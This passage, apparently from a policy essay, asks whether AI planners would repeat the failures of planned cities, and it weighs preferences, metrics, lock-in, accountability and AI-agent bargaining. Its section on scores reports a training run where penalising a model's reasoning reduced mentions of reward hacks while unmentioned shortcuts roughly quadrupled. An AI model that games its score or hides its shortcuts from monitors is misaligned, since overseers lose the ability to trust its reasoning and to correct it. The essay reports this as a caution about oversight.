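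Some knowledge doesn't exist until people have to choose. Séb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* quotes Bertaud's remark that planners "cannot possibly know" why households pick one location over another, and argues that people reveal such reasons only through what they do. In 1987, for example, no interviewer could have learned which winners of Ahmedabad's housing lottery would turn down or leave their houses, because nobody yet knew where the houses would be. Some of the women may also not have known how much they would miss their neighbours until they had moved.

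People may also hide what they do know. Shalizi points out that factory managers lied to Soviet planners about their resources, and that there is no good mathematical remedy. A resident who knows the interview will help decide the route of a new road has a reason to exaggerate how much noise bothers them. An AI system could compare people's answers with records of their behaviour, but it would need the kind of detailed personal data NEOM wanted to collect. Trials that people can leave are a better check, since someone who leaves gives up something real.

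### Scores and aims

An AI planner that knew everything about its residents would still need a goal. Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet mathematician who helped invent linear programming, avoided the question of what the goal should be by fixing the proportions of goods in advance. But someone has to choose those proportions, such as three nappies for every towel, before a computer can work out how to make as many sets as possible.

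Voting on plans doesn't remove this difficulty, as Shalizi explains, because citizens can only vote on summaries. If they approve "more homes near jobs", officials or a computer must still decide which street will lose its sunlight, and that is as much a choice between people's interests as the vote was. A dictator wouldn't remove the difficulty either, since nobody has real preferences about 12 billion quantities. An AI system could predict what each resident would prefer, but if half of them want quiet and half want shops, accurate predictions won't settle the dispute. Mökander and Schroeder make the general point that people can use science to find the means to an end, but not to choose the end.

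Chinese housing officials had a measure for sunlight but none for commuting. An AI planner could weigh sunlight, commuting, rents and noise together, so it would be less likely to make such a crude mistake. But a system that searches more thoroughly for a high score is also more likely to find ways of scoring well that its designers never intended.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example, a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or "reward hack", is a way to earn the score without doing the task, such as altering the test that checks a program instead of repairing the program.

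The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by about 26 per cent, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). Mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

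An overseer who counted only the words would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse. French peasants had responded similarly to the window tax. The model did not need a plan to deceive, because training strengthened whatever earned a better score.

This was a small run that Google did not use for any released model, and a planning system might be easier to check. Google's policy is not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning, so that the reasoning remains useful as evidence. As a similar safeguard, a government could keep some evidence, such as an annual survey of residents, out of its AI planner's score. The survey would then be more likely to reveal a fault, though officials would still have to act on it.

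Replacing a bad measure with a better-sounding one may not be enough. Kommers and colleagues cite a large social media platform that said it had changed its recommendations to favour "meaningful" interactions. Critics disputed whether it had done so or had just swapped one superficial measure for another.

### Changing a bad rule

The best reason to expect AI-designed institutions to do less lasting harm than planned cities is that institutions are easier to change. A government can change a tax rate in a year, but it can't move Ceilândia closer to the ministries. An AI planner could also monitor results continuously and propose a correction within days.

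However, much of the lock-in in the cities came from law. Chandigarh could allow three apartments in a house without demolishing anything. The ban lasts because existing owners defend it and courts and officials uphold it. A rule written by an AI system would also gain supporters among the people who benefited from it. And frequent changes don't amount to correction if residents have no say in what counts as a mistake, and EPCOT's tenants would have had none.

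Constant revision also has drawbacks. Krier, who generally favours flexible rules, accepts that endlessly renegotiating property rights would discourage investment. The Tanzanian families who built solid houses expected to keep their plots.

Software is also easy to copy, so many places may end up with the same system. Suppose 100 towns each use a different set of housing rules, and each set has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious fault. On average, ten towns will suffer. Their officials can look at the other ninety to see what has gone wrong, and some residents can move. If all 100 towns use one system with the same 10 per cent chance of a fault, the average is still ten, but either no town suffers or all of them do. If they all do, there is no unaffected town to compare with or move to. Even if a better system halved the risk to 5 per cent, people could still reasonably prefer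 the variety.

Mökander and Schroeder count such standardisation of decisions among the problems that arise when AI works "too well". They warn that fixing these problems can conflict with fixing AI that works badly. For instance, making one system more accurate gives every town a stronger reason to adopt it, which could standardise decisions further.

In a separate essay, Shalizi argues that people can almost never know in advance which institution will work best, or when new conditions will make an old one fail. He recommends experiments, with other institutions monitoring them and deciding when to stop. AI could make such experiments easier to design and assess, as long as governments don't use one system everywhere.

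### Who can refuse

Better plans do not make planners accountable. An AI system could have recommended that the Saudi government build a compact round city, and the authorities could still have demolished al-Khuraybah to make room for it. Courts and votes, rather than the quality of Haussmann's plan, protected property owners in Paris.

AI might remove some of the checks that planners faced in the cities. Chandigarh's labourers, Tanzania's peasants and the young Bertaud in Tlemcen could obstruct or soften a plan because the authorities needed their work. If a government can issue permits, inspect buildings and assign homes with software, it needs fewer people who might refuse to cooperate.

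Krier expects AI to help the other side too. It could audit public spending, detect when an industry has captured its regulator, and settle disputes cheaply. A street trader in Chandigarh who could not afford a lawyer would have benefited from a good automated one. But Krier concedes, following the economist Daron Acemoglu, that rulers cannot make a binding promise to give up an advantage, because nobody stands above them to enforce it. NEOM's board received a thorough audit in 2024, but little changed for more than a year.

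AI planners therefore most resemble city planners when the AI serves a government that people can't remove. The resemblance is much weaker when an elected government uses AI for advice and people can take their complaints to court. Even then, voters may find it hard to tell whether their minister made a decision or merely signed one made by the AI.

### From a few cities to other institutions

The famous cases are too few to support a prediction. If only 55 per cent of planned cities did serious harm, five picked at random would all be harmful about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Finding serious harm in all five would therefore leave it quite possible that nearly half of planned cities do no serious harm. The famous cases are not even a random sample, and Chandigarh and Brasília are not independent tests because they followed much the same doctrine. The new towns around Paris and the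 serviced plots in Tanzania point to better results from more modest plans.

Institutions also differ greatly from buildings. A new tax doesn't require clearing a village, and a government can try it in one region first. But many of the harms in the cities came from rules about who could live where. In Santiago, the harm came from an administrative decision about where families would live, which is the sort of decision governments might hand to AI.

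In some ways the record may understate the danger of AI planners. The cities' planners never controlled the whole economy, so residents could buy food and find work outside the plan. People also got around the rules, as shopkeepers and home builders did in Brasília. An AI system that enforced every rule promptly would have prevented these workarounds, and nobody would have found out how useful they were.

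### Rules, bargains and many centres

People who accept much of the case against central planning have proposed other roles for AI. For example, AI could help set general rules and leave particular decisions to the people affected, much as a street plan does. Krier gives the state this kind of role, as a "framework guarantor" that would define property, enforce contracts and forbid acts such as releasing a deadly pathogen, which no payment could make acceptable.

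General rules still favour some people over others. The law has to start by giving residents either a right to make noise or a right to quiet, and anyone who wants the other has to pay for it. Krier acknowledges this and would begin with the rights that courts have already established. In Paris, landlords would then have started with the right not to connect their buildings to the sewer.

Krier wants AI agents to bargain on people's behalf within the rules. The economist Ronald Coase argued that neighbours could settle their conflicts by paying one another if bargaining cost nothing. It usually costs too much, because people have to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, thinks AI agents could do this for almost nothing. A lorry's agent might pay to use a street where a child has asthma, or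 choose another route if the price was too high. In a programme thesis for ARIA, a British research funding agency, Obadia (2026) similarly imagines AI agents as "our faithful representatives", who negotiate and check agreements for people.

Suppose, for example, that an owner in Chandigarh, where dividing houses into apartments is banned, would gain 3 million rupees by dividing a house into three, and that each of ten neighbours would accept 200,000 rupees for the extra traffic. The owner could pay them 2 million in total, and everyone would be better off than under the ban. But if one neighbour demands 1.5 million, the total rises to 3.3 million, which is more than the owner would gain, so the deal fails.

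To prevent this, Krier suggests that neighbours privately enter the lowest sum they would take. Software would then make them all a single offer at the same price, so that nobody gains by exaggerating. That works only if no one's own figure can set the price. Suppose nine neighbours would accept 200,000 and the tenth needs 250,000. The lowest common price that satisfies everyone is 250,000, or 2.5 million in total. If the tenth claims to need 290,000 and the owner still agrees to the new total of 2.9 million, the tenth gains 40,000 by exaggerating. Krier also suggests taxing people on the values they claim. This would discourage exaggeration, but it would also burden someone who honestly puts a very high value on a quiet street.

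Krier's system could also include people a neighbourhood survey would miss. Agents for the families who want the new apartments could bid against the objectors. But families can bid only what they can afford, and Krier gives the example of a poor farmer who accepts a small payment to let a factory pollute because he needs cash. Krier would therefore decide some questions by equal votes and give poor people public vouchers for agents.

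In a comment published by the Cosmos Institute, which ran Krier's essay, a reader objects that people with more powerful agents could still outwit everyone else. Krier expects good agents to become as common as good phones, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, because a slightly better negotiating agent might benefit its owner at other people's expense, which a slightly better phone does not.

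Much also depends on who runs the agents. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that outcomes will depend on whether agents work inside one company's platform or across several. If one company supplied the agents for both the owner and the neighbours, it could shape every bargain in the city. *AI Mediators* (2026) argues that the design of agents needs mediation to make the results fair, efficient and stable, and tests the idea on automated bargaining agents. Such mediation would correct some faults of free bargaining, but it would also bring back a central designer, with a narrower task.

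Shared ownership would spread control more widely. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) classifies ways for communities to run parts of AI together, such as data cooperatives modelled on credit unions. It covers five layers of shared resources: data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy. At each layer, Garrido-Merchán judges an institution by how well it follows eight principles that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom drew from fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had long managed successfully. Under these principles, most people affected by a rule can help to change it, monitors answer to the users, and outside authorities respect the users' right to organise. Brasília's officials denied squatters that right when they suppressed their associations.

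Garrido-Merchán recognises several obstacles, including members who take without contributing, projects that are open only in name, and a shortage of computing power outside a few firms and states. Because of that shortage, a hundred towns could end up building their own planning systems on the same company's model. They might then all make the same mistakes, which would defeat the purpose of planning separately. Ostrom's principles also call for a clear boundary around the community, which keeps people out. The homeowners of old Chandigarh organised, went to court and protected a resource they shared, at the expense of people who wanted to live there.

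The philosopher William MacAskill proposes that society aim for "viatopia", which *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* describes as a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a nearly ideal future. Nobody would have to design the ideal society in advance. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a collection of his essays, lists ways of keeping options open, including preventing autocracy after the arrival of very capable AI and making commitments that are explicitly temporary. An AI-designed rule might, for example, expire after ten years unless the people living under it renewed it. If Chandigarh's 1960 rule against dividing houses had worked that way, its supporters would have had to persuade residents to renew it every decade.

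MacAskill thinks it is unclear how much anyone can do to improve the long-run future, and he calls this the strongest argument against his approach. Keeping options open can also harm people who need something now. While landlords in Paris fought to keep sewer connections optional, their tenants continued to live beside cesspits.
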